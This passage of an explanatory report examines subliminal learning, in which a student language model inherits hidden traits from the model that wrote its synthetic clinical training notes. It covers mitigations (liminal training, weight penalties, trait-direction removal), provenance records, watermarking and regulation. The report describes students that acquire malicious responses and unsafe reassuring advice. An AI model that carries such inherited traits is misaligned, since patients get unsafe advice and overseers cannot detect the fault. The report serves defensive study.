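Schrodi and colleagues mixed text from a Qwen generator and a Gemma generator that had the same hidden preference. This typically suppressed transfer of the preference to the student model, even though every example came from a biased model. The preference probably affects the two models' word choices differently, so only part of the text carries a signal compatible with the student's weights.

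Adding clean text also reduces transfer. In a phantom transfer experiment, Feng and colleagues kept the requests fixed and replaced some of the biased answers with clean ones. Transfer weakened at every LoRA rank and in full fine-tuning, and disappeared when the biased share was small enough. Real notes, which a hospital might add anyway to prevent model collapse, could weaken the transfer of a generator's trait in the same way.

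Mixing generators creates more work for clinicians, who have to check samples from each one. It also doesn't remove faults that all the generators share. In the study of invented patients described earlier, all seven open models generated too few Hispanic patients, so combining them would not have corrected the shortage.

Rewording the prompts takes less work. The generator's notes stay the same, but the student trains on reworded versions of the requests the generator answered. Schrodi's team found that this also mostly suppressed transfer. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* reports less success with mathematics. GPT-5 wrote 5,184 versions of the instruction that accompanied each problem, but students still acquired the preference in many cases. The rewording may have had less effect because the problems themselves did not change.

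Reworded prompts may also hide a trait without removing it. Egan and colleagues cite two studies in which a trait disappeared when the system prompt used in testing differed from the one used in training. A hospital should therefore test its student model with the prompt its software will use, and again if that prompt changes.

A biased model that rewords the notes can leave new traces in them, because it chooses new words. Gisler and colleagues found that faithful paraphrases by a model with a preference for dolphins passed on that preference. Blank and colleagues obtained a similar result with Llama 3.1 and a preference for tigers, using a stricter filter. A hospital that asked its generator to rephrase finished notes could therefore add to the problem. A different model might remove some of the traces, but it could also remove facts, as Llama did in the rewriting experiments described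 earlier.

### Holding the student back early in training

*On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, from September 2026, tested a change to the training. It used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, Gemma 3 with 4 billion and Llama 3 with 8 billion. Each student trained on either 7,500 number sequences or up to 1,024 worked solutions to mathematics problems. A copy of the same model that had a preference for a particular animal wrote this training data.

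Their method, liminal training, adds a penalty for departing from the base model's predictions:

$$L(\theta, t) = L_{\text{text}}(\theta) + \lambda(t)\, D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\theta_0} \,\|\, p_\theta)$$

Here $L_{\text{text}}$ is the ordinary training loss. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}$, is zero when the student gives every token the same probability as the base model, and grows as their predictions move apart. The weight $\lambda(t)$ stays at 1 for the first of three passes through the data, then falls steadily to zero. This keeps the student close to the base model at first and lets it learn more freely later.

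With number sequences, the average increase in the probability of naming the animal fell from 3.0 to 0.2 percentage points. With mathematics, the researchers could also measure what the penalty cost in task learning:

| Student | Rise in naming the animal: ordinary training | With penalty | Gain in mathematics score: ordinary training | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.1 | 0.0 | 28.7 | 26.1 |
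| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.0 | −0.1 | 14.9 | 18.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.3 | −0.1 | 12.5 | 13.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.9 | 0.3 | 34.8 | 27.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 13.3 | 4.1 | 23.9 | 25.4 |
| Average | 3.3 | 0.9 | 23.0 | 22.2 |

The penalty reduced performance only slightly on average, but Llama's mathematics score fell by 7 percentage points, even though Llama had barely acquired the trait the penalty was meant to prevent. The penalty also left much of the strongest trait in place. Gemma's probability of naming the wolf rose from 3% to 57% with ordinary training and to 23% with the penalty.

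In another test, GPT-4.1 nano wrote the solutions in French, and the smallest Qwen model trained on them. The researchers then asked this student questions in English:

| Training | Answers in French | Mathematics score |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 5.5% | 29.3% |
| Ordinary | 74.6% | 59.1% |
| Liminal | 5.5% | 51.8% |
| Penalty in the first pass only | 7.3% | 56.4% |
| Penalty in the last pass only | 39.1% | 42.0% |

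The percentages of French answers are averages over training. The generator and student had different base models, and the French was easy to see, so the method can also suppress some visible habits. Applying the penalty early worked much better than applying it late.

For a hospital, the extra computation would be modest. Each training step needs another pass through the base model, but with LoRA the program can switch off the trained addition, so it needs no second copy of the weights. The clinical drawbacks are harder to predict. The penalty pulls the student towards the base model, which helps only if the base model behaves better than the generator. If both reassure patients too readily, the penalty will not correct this. It could also slow the learning of good follow-up advice by holding the student close to the base model's existing ways of giving advice.

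The researchers also tried freezing some of the model's layers, because Schrodi's team had found that training a single early layer was enough to pass on a trait. Freezing reduced transfer only partly, and mathematics scores fell as they froze more layers. Transfer still occurred when they ended training once the model's predictions on held-out text stopped improving.

Researchers testing liminal training also tried to study misalignment, but could not get it to pass reliably between their models, so their results do not show whether the method blocks dangerous traits. They also did not comprehensively measure its effect on calibration (how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy), which would matter for uncertain diagnoses.

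### When regularisation strengthens transfer

Regularisation restrains training so that the model fits the data in a simpler way instead of memorising individual examples. Developers can do this by penalising large changes to the weights or training fewer weights, and adding more varied examples has a similar effect. In November 2026, Feng and colleagues reported that limiting how much a student can change increased the transfer of hidden preferences, although some earlier work on emergent misalignment suggests that such limits reduce the unwanted traits a student acquires.

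Their results with low LoRA ranks, described earlier, are one example. They also tested weight penalties directly. After each training step, one of these penalties shrinks every weight $\theta$ in the LoRA addition:

$$\theta \leftarrow (1 - \eta\lambda)\,\theta$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. A student with a rank of 128 was trained on 10,000 number sequences from a generator that favoured cats. It named the cat 0% of the time without the penalty and 78% of the time with a well-chosen penalty.

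Without the penalty, the changes to the student's weights were spread over the equivalent of about 37 independent directions, compared with about 1.4 with the penalty. This may explain why the preference survived. It fits the team's view that a preference is a simple change to the model, so a penalty that discourages complicated changes doesn't remove it.

This seems to conflict with the September study, but Feng's team did not test liminal training. A weight penalty still allows the student to imitate the generator's text in a simple way. Liminal training penalises changes in the student's predictions, which may explain why it works. The strength of the penalty probably matters too. In Feng's experiments with preference data, moderately increasing a setting that keeps the student close to its starting model strengthened transfer, but a much larger increase weakened it.

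Training all the weights without a penalty might therefore offer some protection. In phantom transfer, a student with a LoRA rank of 2 named Catholicism 53% of the time, compared with 14% for a student with all its weights trained. Feng and colleagues also studied a generator that answered in French whenever a question contained a woman's name. Low-rank students picked up this behaviour by learning the generator's probabilities for number sequences, but students with all their weights trained did not.

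However, full training needs much more memory, and it no longer protects against transfer when the training data contains enough different examples, as the earlier results with number sequences showed. A hospital that changes the rank, the penalty or the number of notes should therefore repeat its tests.

### Precautions against a known trait

A hospital that knows which trait to guard against can use a more targeted method. Liu, Dong and Fan (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, limited how far a student model could move along a direction calibrated to the trait. This cut the transfer of malicious responses from 29.55% to 6.45%, with little loss of accuracy on the main task. Unlike the September study, this one tested a harmful trait, but a rate of 6.45% would still be far too high for clinical software.

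Egan and colleagues describe two other methods. A developer can leave the divergence tokens out of the training loss, or can use inoculation prompting, which means adding the prompt that evokes the trait to every training example. With that prompt present, the student's weights need to change less to fit the generator's wording. The finished model is then used without the prompt.

Their own method, STIFLE, can remove a trait as well as find it. If $\Delta$ is the change in the student's weights during training and $\hat{u}$ is the estimated direction of the trait, the corrected weights are

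$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \Delta - \alpha\,\langle \Delta, \hat{u} \rangle\,\hat{u}$$

Setting $\alpha$ to 1 removes all movement in that direction. In experiments, this kind of correction suppressed animal preferences with almost no effect on the students' other tasks. But the correction depends on how accurate the estimated direction is, and as noted earlier, the estimate may be unreliable for a trait such as reassurance that is part of the clinical task. Removing that direction could then make the follow-up advice worse.

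### What a provenance record should hold

Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking where text came from and testing the generator directly. A provenance record for synthetic notes should contain at least the following:

| Record | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Generator's name and exact version | Finding all its notes if someone later discovers a fault |
| Generator's base model | Checking whether it shares starting weights with a student |
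| System prompt, requests and sampling settings | Reproducing the notes and finding instructions that could have caused a trait |
| Source data | Tracing errors to real notes or invented profiles, and seeing whether a model drafted the source |
| Filters and any model that selected notes | Checking what they removed and whether the selection favoured a trait |
| Human edits, with the original draft | Separating the clinician's wording from the model's |

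The hospital should keep a record of which language model wrote the notes, both with the notes and with each model trained on them. If a supplier withdraws a language model, the hospital can then find the notes it wrote and the models trained on those notes.

Recording these details is easy when the program generates the notes, but recovering them years later may be impossible. A hospital can save its own prompt to a closed model, but it may not know which base model the supplier used or what hidden instructions the supplier added. The record also needs protection, because a prompt built from a real note contains patient data.

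### Marking model-written text in health records

Tracking where text came from is harder when model-written text enters ordinary patient records. Duke AI Health's *AI Health Roundup* (2026) describes a perspective by Nargessi and colleagues, accepted by *npj Digital Medicine*, on the danger of mixing human and AI-generated text in these records. The perspective reviews technical and policy measures for keeping the AI-generated text traceable.

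*AI Transparency on FHIR*, a draft guide from the health data standards organisation HL7, requires software that follows it to label any record that AI has produced or changed. FHIR is a widely used format for exchanging health data. The software can also attach a provenance record with the model and version, the prompts, the patient data supplied and the people who checked the result. This record is optional, so its absence does not mean that people wrote the text.

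The label is the same whether a model wrote an entire record or filled in one field, and it does not show whether a clinician reviewed the result. Software can also label individual fields, but if a hospital stores a discharge summary as one block of text, a label on that block does not show which sentences came from the model and which from the doctor. The guide's list of details to record does not specifically mention the base model, so a hospital concerned about hidden transfer would need to add it.

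Shih (2026), in *Clinical Model Autophagy*, proposes marking every AI-assisted entry automatically, so clinicians have no extra work. The software could attach a tamper-evident signature to the entry or put a watermark in the wording. The article is theoretical and reports no trial of the proposal.

A signature stored beside the text may be lost when a doctor copies a paragraph into another note. Editing the text breaks the match with the original signature, which reveals a change but not who wrote each sentence. The signature can also be lost when records move between systems, since HL7's guide does not yet support its older CDA and v2 formats.

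A watermark travels with the words. In a common design, a secret key divides the vocabulary in half at each position, and the generator slightly favours one half. A detector with the key counts the favoured tokens $g$ among all $T$ tokens and calculates

$$z = \frac{g - T/2}{\sqrt{T/4}}$$

Human text should score close to zero. Suppose the generator picks favoured tokens 60% of the time:

| Text | Tokens | Favoured tokens | $z$ |
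|---|---|---|---|
| Original draft | 400 | 240 | 4.0 |
| Draft after a clinician rewrites half | 400 | 220 | 2.0 |
| One copied sentence | 20 | 12 | 0.9 |

Only about one human-written text in 30,000 would get a watermark score of 4 or more by chance, but about one in 44 would score 2 or more. University Hospital Essen produces 2.9 million progress notes a year. If humans wrote that many notes, flagging every one that scored 2 or more would produce about 66,000 false alarms. The copied sentence would be almost impossible to detect. Watermarks are also harder to embed in clinical text where the facts determine the wording, as in lists of drugs and test results.

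*Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* points out that someone can also alter a watermark deliberately. The review adds that provenance doesn't establish accuracy, since a person can write a false statement and a labelled model can write a true one. Another drawback is that a student model trained on watermarked notes might learn the watermark, which is a deliberate statistical pattern in the wording.

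If model-written text isn't marked, a hospital would have to identify it afterwards. In *The detectability paradox*, clinical experts distinguished AI-generated medical reports from human ones with only 60% accuracy, while an automatic classifier reached 98%. Even 98% accuracy may not be enough to clean a training set. If 5% of notes were model-written and the classifier correctly identified 98% of both kinds, about 28% of the notes it flagged would be human. Detectors also tend to do poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text, according to *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, so accuracy could fall on notes from a new scribe or specialty.

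The same article also describes storing everything a model generates and searching it for matches. Across the whole internet, this raises problems of scale and privacy. A hospital could do it more easily for its own AI scribe by keeping each draft with the signed note, under the same protection as the rest of the record. Comparing the two would show what the clinician changed, and a search could find passages copied into later notes. The search would not identify text generated at another hospital or by a chatbot that a doctor used privately.

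Shih also proposes "Human Vaults", separate archives of finalised documents written without generative AI. Hospitals would use them to train and recalibrate models. The archives would give developers a cleaner source of human-written notes but would exclude a growing share of new records. Shih warns that they could preserve old biases against some groups of patients and recommends regular checks of which patients they represent. The archives would also depend on accurate records of how each document was written, because a doctor's signature alone does not show that a person wrote the text.

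## What regulators ask of synthetic training data

A hospital that keeps provenance records and compares its student model with control students does more than regulators require. Rules in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom cover where training data came from, how well the data represent patients, and how well the finished product works. As of late 2026, none of them appears to require a test for traits inherited from the model that wrote the training data. The EU requires makers of general-purpose models to name the models that wrote their synthetic training data, and unofficial British advice recommends that device makers provide the same information.

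### United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that meets the legal definition of a medical device. Its main advice on training data is in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft guide for companies that want to market such software. In the draft, the FDA advises companies that rely on synthetic data to include a "comprehensive explanation of how the data were generated" and say why the data suit the purpose. A full explanation would normally name the generator, but the draft includes no specific request for its version, base model or prompts.

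The draft's other recommendations apply to both real and synthetic data. Developers should describe the limits of each dataset and compare its patients with the intended patients by sex, age, race and severity of disease. The generated colon cancer records with hardly any women would fail this comparison. Developers should also keep test data away from the people building the model and generally take it from different clinical sites.

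The FDA also warns about irrelevant features that appear in both training and test data. If every photograph of a melanoma includes a ruler, a model may learn to recognise rulers, and test photographs with the same rulers will not reveal the mistake. The same could happen with notes if one AI scribe drafted both the training set and the "real" test set.

FDA guidance is not binding even when final, and this document is still a draft. In October 2026, the agency listed finishing it among its top priorities for the next 12 months, along with a first draft of guidance on generative AI (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

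The agency is at an earlier stage with generative AI. It published a discussion paper in August 2026. The official page, FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, states that the paper changes no policy and sets no expectations for evidence. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes a two-stage assessment of the finished device. Developers would first run benchmarks, then confirm the results under realistic conditions, for example with past patients' data or through a "shadow deployment", in which the software runs alongside normal care without affecting it.

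Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the benchmarks could cover safety behaviour and communication as well as clinical knowledge. For software that advises on how urgently a patient needs care, the FDA is considering the harm from advising too little care and from advising too much. Counting these errors separately exposed the reassuring student in the two-generator example.

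Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) suggests that formal policy could be months or years away. The FDA also has more than 500 comments to consider, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

### European Union

The EU's AI Act will make some training data requirements binding. It classes AI in a medical device as high-risk if an outside body must assess the device before sale. A regulation amending the Act took effect on 27 July 2026, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports. It delayed the high-risk rules for AI in medical devices until 2 August 2028. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* attributes the delay to unfinished technical standards, assessment systems and official guidelines.

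Article 10 of the Act, on data governance, will require developers to document their design choices, where their data came from, and how they collected and prepared it. They will also have to look for biases that could harm health or lead to discrimination, and take steps to reduce them. The training and test sets must be relevant, sufficiently representative of the intended patients and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors.

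A synthetic note's origins include both the source of its patient details and the model that wrote it, but Article 10 does not mention the model. The Act's separate list of technical documents includes a description of any pretrained systems or tools from other companies used in development. A regulator could read this as covering the model that wrote the notes, but this is not explicit in the text.

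Makers of general-purpose models have the clearest duty to name the models that generated their synthetic training data. They must publish a summary of their training content, and the official template has a section for naming those models. A hospital could therefore find out whether another company's model helped to train its base model. But the duty would not normally extend to a hospital that fine-tunes the model on 10,000 clinical summaries, or to whoever supplied them.

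The AI Act also presents synthetic data as a way to protect privacy. The 2024 version let developers use sensitive information such as ethnicity to detect bias only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. The 2026 amendment extended the legal basis for this use, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Real records matter for detecting bias because a test that uses synthetic patients may reproduce the stereotypes of the model that generated them.

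The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to provide clinical evidence that a device is safe and performs as intended, and to keep collecting evidence after it goes on sale. It contains no specific rules on synthetic training data.

Another EU law, the European Health Data Space, could make real notes easier to obtain. It came into force in March 2025, and most of its rules on reusing health data for research and development apply from March 2029. Public bodies will then be able to let developers use health records in secure computing environments, including to train and test medical algorithms. A device maker could then test a student model on patient records from several hospitals.

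### When synthetic notes are personal data

The GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, applies to information about an identifiable person. A synthetic note may still be covered. SYNTHIA, an EU-funded project on synthetic health data, treated this as an open question in a poster presented in December 2026. Whether the law applies depends on whether someone could identify a patient, link the data to other information about the patient, or single out one person's record.

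The privacy risks depend on how the notes are generated. A note about an invented patient will usually fall outside the GDPR, unless the generator reproduces memorised facts about a real person. A reworded note still contains details of a real patient's history, which may identify the patient even without a name. A hospital that fine-tunes a generator on real notes is using personal data and needs a legal basis for the training, even if everything the generator later writes is anonymous.

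Anonymous notes also fall outside the GDPR's record-keeping duties, so a publisher that succeeds in protecting patients may have less obligation to document how it made the notes.

### United Kingdom

The Medical Devices Regulations 2002 govern medical devices in Great Britain (*Impact of AI on the regulation of medical products*, by the MHRA, the UK's medicines and devices regulator). The most detailed British advice on synthetic data is *Synthetic data for development of AI as a medical device* (Reich, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025), which sets out questions for manufacturers to answer. It comes from an expert group convened by the MHRA and the PHG Foundation, a health policy think-tank, and is not official MHRA guidance. It mainly covers tables of data and expressly excludes free text such as clinical notes, though the group expects some of its principles to be useful there.

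Several of the questions would apply well to clinical notes. Manufacturers should say which generation model they used, how they chose its settings and whether anyone has validated the model. They should consider whether it could amplify biases in the source data, and whether they are reusing data generated for another purpose. If they used synthetic data over several training cycles, they should explain how they guarded against model collapse.

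Reich and colleagues also ask how the generation method differs from the device's own model. A thorough answer could reveal that the generator and the device's model share a base model. But the document does not mention hidden traits, and a manufacturer can describe its methods as different even when the two models share starting weights.

The group distinguishes four levels of reliance on synthetic data, from supplementing a large real dataset to relying mainly on synthetic data without further real evidence. The invented hospital's training set is at the fourth level. The group advises against purely synthetic regulatory evidence without a very strong justification, and says riskier devices should generally rely less on synthetic data. Testing on unseen real data is the gold standard, though regulators may sometimes accept synthetic test data.

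The group recommends putting fidelity ahead of privacy methods such as differential privacy, and protecting patients by restricting access to the synthetic data. This avoids the loss of usefulness seen in notes generated with strong differential privacy, but fewer outsiders can examine the data for faults.

The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Programme Report* includes a case study on generating and validating synthetic data for AutoImpression, a Philips product.

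| | FDA draft guidance | EU AI Act | MHRA expert group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Draft, not binding | Binding for high-risk medical devices from August 2028 | Unofficial, excludes free text |
| Origin of data | Explain how synthetic data were generated | Document the origin and preparation of data | Describe the source data, model and settings |
| Representativeness | Compare with intended patients | Sufficiently representative for the purpose | Compare with real data and intended patients |
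| Bias | Identify and reduce it | Examine and reduce it | Check whether the generator amplifies it |
| Privacy | Keep stored data secure | GDPR applies to personal data | Restrict access to protect patients |
| Testing | Independent test data, generally from other sites | Accuracy tests, with clinical evidence under device law | Real data preferred |
| Name the generator? | Not explicitly | Only makers of general-purpose models | Yes |
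| Test for inherited traits? | No | No | No |

### Who holds which information

These rules may not fully apply to the invented hospital. In the United States, software that supports a clinician can fall outside device regulation if the clinician can independently review the basis for its advice. The hospital's software drafts advice for a clinician to check, so whether it would be regulated as a device depends on how it works in practice. The EU has lighter device rules for some products that a hospital makes and uses itself.

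Suppose instead that a company sells the follow-up software to hospitals. It bought the 10,000 summaries from a dataset publisher, which had used another company's generator to write them. The information needed to assess hidden transfer is then spread across several organisations:

| Organisation | What it knows | What it may not know |
|---|---|---|
| Generator's maker | Base model, later training, hidden instructions | That its text trained a medical model |
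| Dataset's publisher | Prompts, patient profiles, filters | The generator's base model and training |
| Device's maker | The student's base model, training settings and test results | How the generator acquired its habits |
| Hospital using the device | Patients' outcomes and clinicians' corrections | Any of the above |

If the generator and student came from the same 8-billion-parameter model, every organisation involved might miss it, because the generator's maker and the device's maker each know the origin of only their own model. Even the generator's maker cannot know everything the generator learned from, since generative models are often trained on datasets too large for their developers to know in full, as the FDA notes in a background paper.

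The FDA's discussion paper describes a partial solution in which makers of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other products are built, could voluntarily file confidential information with the agency. The file could include the origin of training data, known failures and results for different groups of patients, according to Hall Render. A device maker with permission could refer to the file in its own application without seeing the contents, but would still have to prove that its device is safe.

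The proposal concerns the model inside the device. A generator that wrote the training notes is not part of the finished product, so its maker might have no reason to file anything. If both makers did file, an FDA reviewer could compare the base models, but only if someone told the reviewer which generator had written the notes.

In the EU, the AI Act will require makers of high-risk systems to have written agreements with suppliers of tools, services and components, covering the information needed to comply with the Act. These suppliers could include a company that sells notes for training AI. The requirement does not cover suppliers that release their tools, services or components publicly under a free and open-source licence, except for general-purpose models, so a freely shared dataset could come with much less information.

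A device maker does not have to wait for these rules. Hall Render recommends contracts that cover versions, audits and notice of updates for models a product depends on. The maker of the follow-up software could ask its dataset publisher for the same terms, plus disclosure of the generator's base model. If the publisher could not identify that model, the device maker could choose another dataset or plan more tests.

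### Whether tests on real patients are enough

There is a good case for judging only the finished device. A patient wrongly told to wait suffers the same harm whether the software learned the error from a generator's hidden signal or from real doctors' notes, and a test that counts such errors covers both causes. Nobody has yet shown hidden transfer through clinical notes, so a compulsory test for it could add cost without a proven benefit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) argues more broadly that badly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful tools.

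The objection is that performance tests cover only the intended task. This objection is fairly weak for software that only drafts follow-up advice, since a trait that never affects the advice will not affect patients. It is stronger for a medical chatbot, which must handle questions its developers did not foresee. It also applies if a hospital later uses the follow-up software to answer patients' messages.

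Even on the intended task, harmful behaviour can be too rare to detect. Suppose a hospital runs the software in shadow deployment for a year, with 10,000 discharges and 300 urgent patients. If the software tells none of these 300 to wait, the true rate could still be about 1%, because

$$(1 - 0.01)^{300} \approx 0.05$$

The same applies to the earlier example of a student that gives unsafe advice in half of the cases involving a drug that 1% of patients take. The hospital would see only about three urgent patients on that drug in the year, and the chance that all three would get safe advice is one in eight. If one or two got unsafe advice, the errors would probably look like isolated mistakes.

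If 100 hospitals used the same company's software, they would see about 300 such patients a year, and about 150 of them would get unsafe drafts. The company could spot the pattern if the hospitals reported clinicians' corrections and it grouped them by drug. According to Arnold & Porter, the FDA is asking whether stronger monitoring after sale could justify accepting more uncertainty beforehand, and who should be responsible for that monitoring. For a trait like this one, pooled monitoring would work better than a larger test at one hospital, but some patients could receive bad advice before anyone noticed.

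A provenance record showing which language model wrote the training data would let device makers test for a fault in that model as soon as its developer discovered it, instead of waiting for enough errors to accumulate. The record cannot replace tests on real patients, since a well-documented model may still have an undiscovered fault. But regulators could require the record without first settling whether models pass hidden traits to other models through clinical notes.
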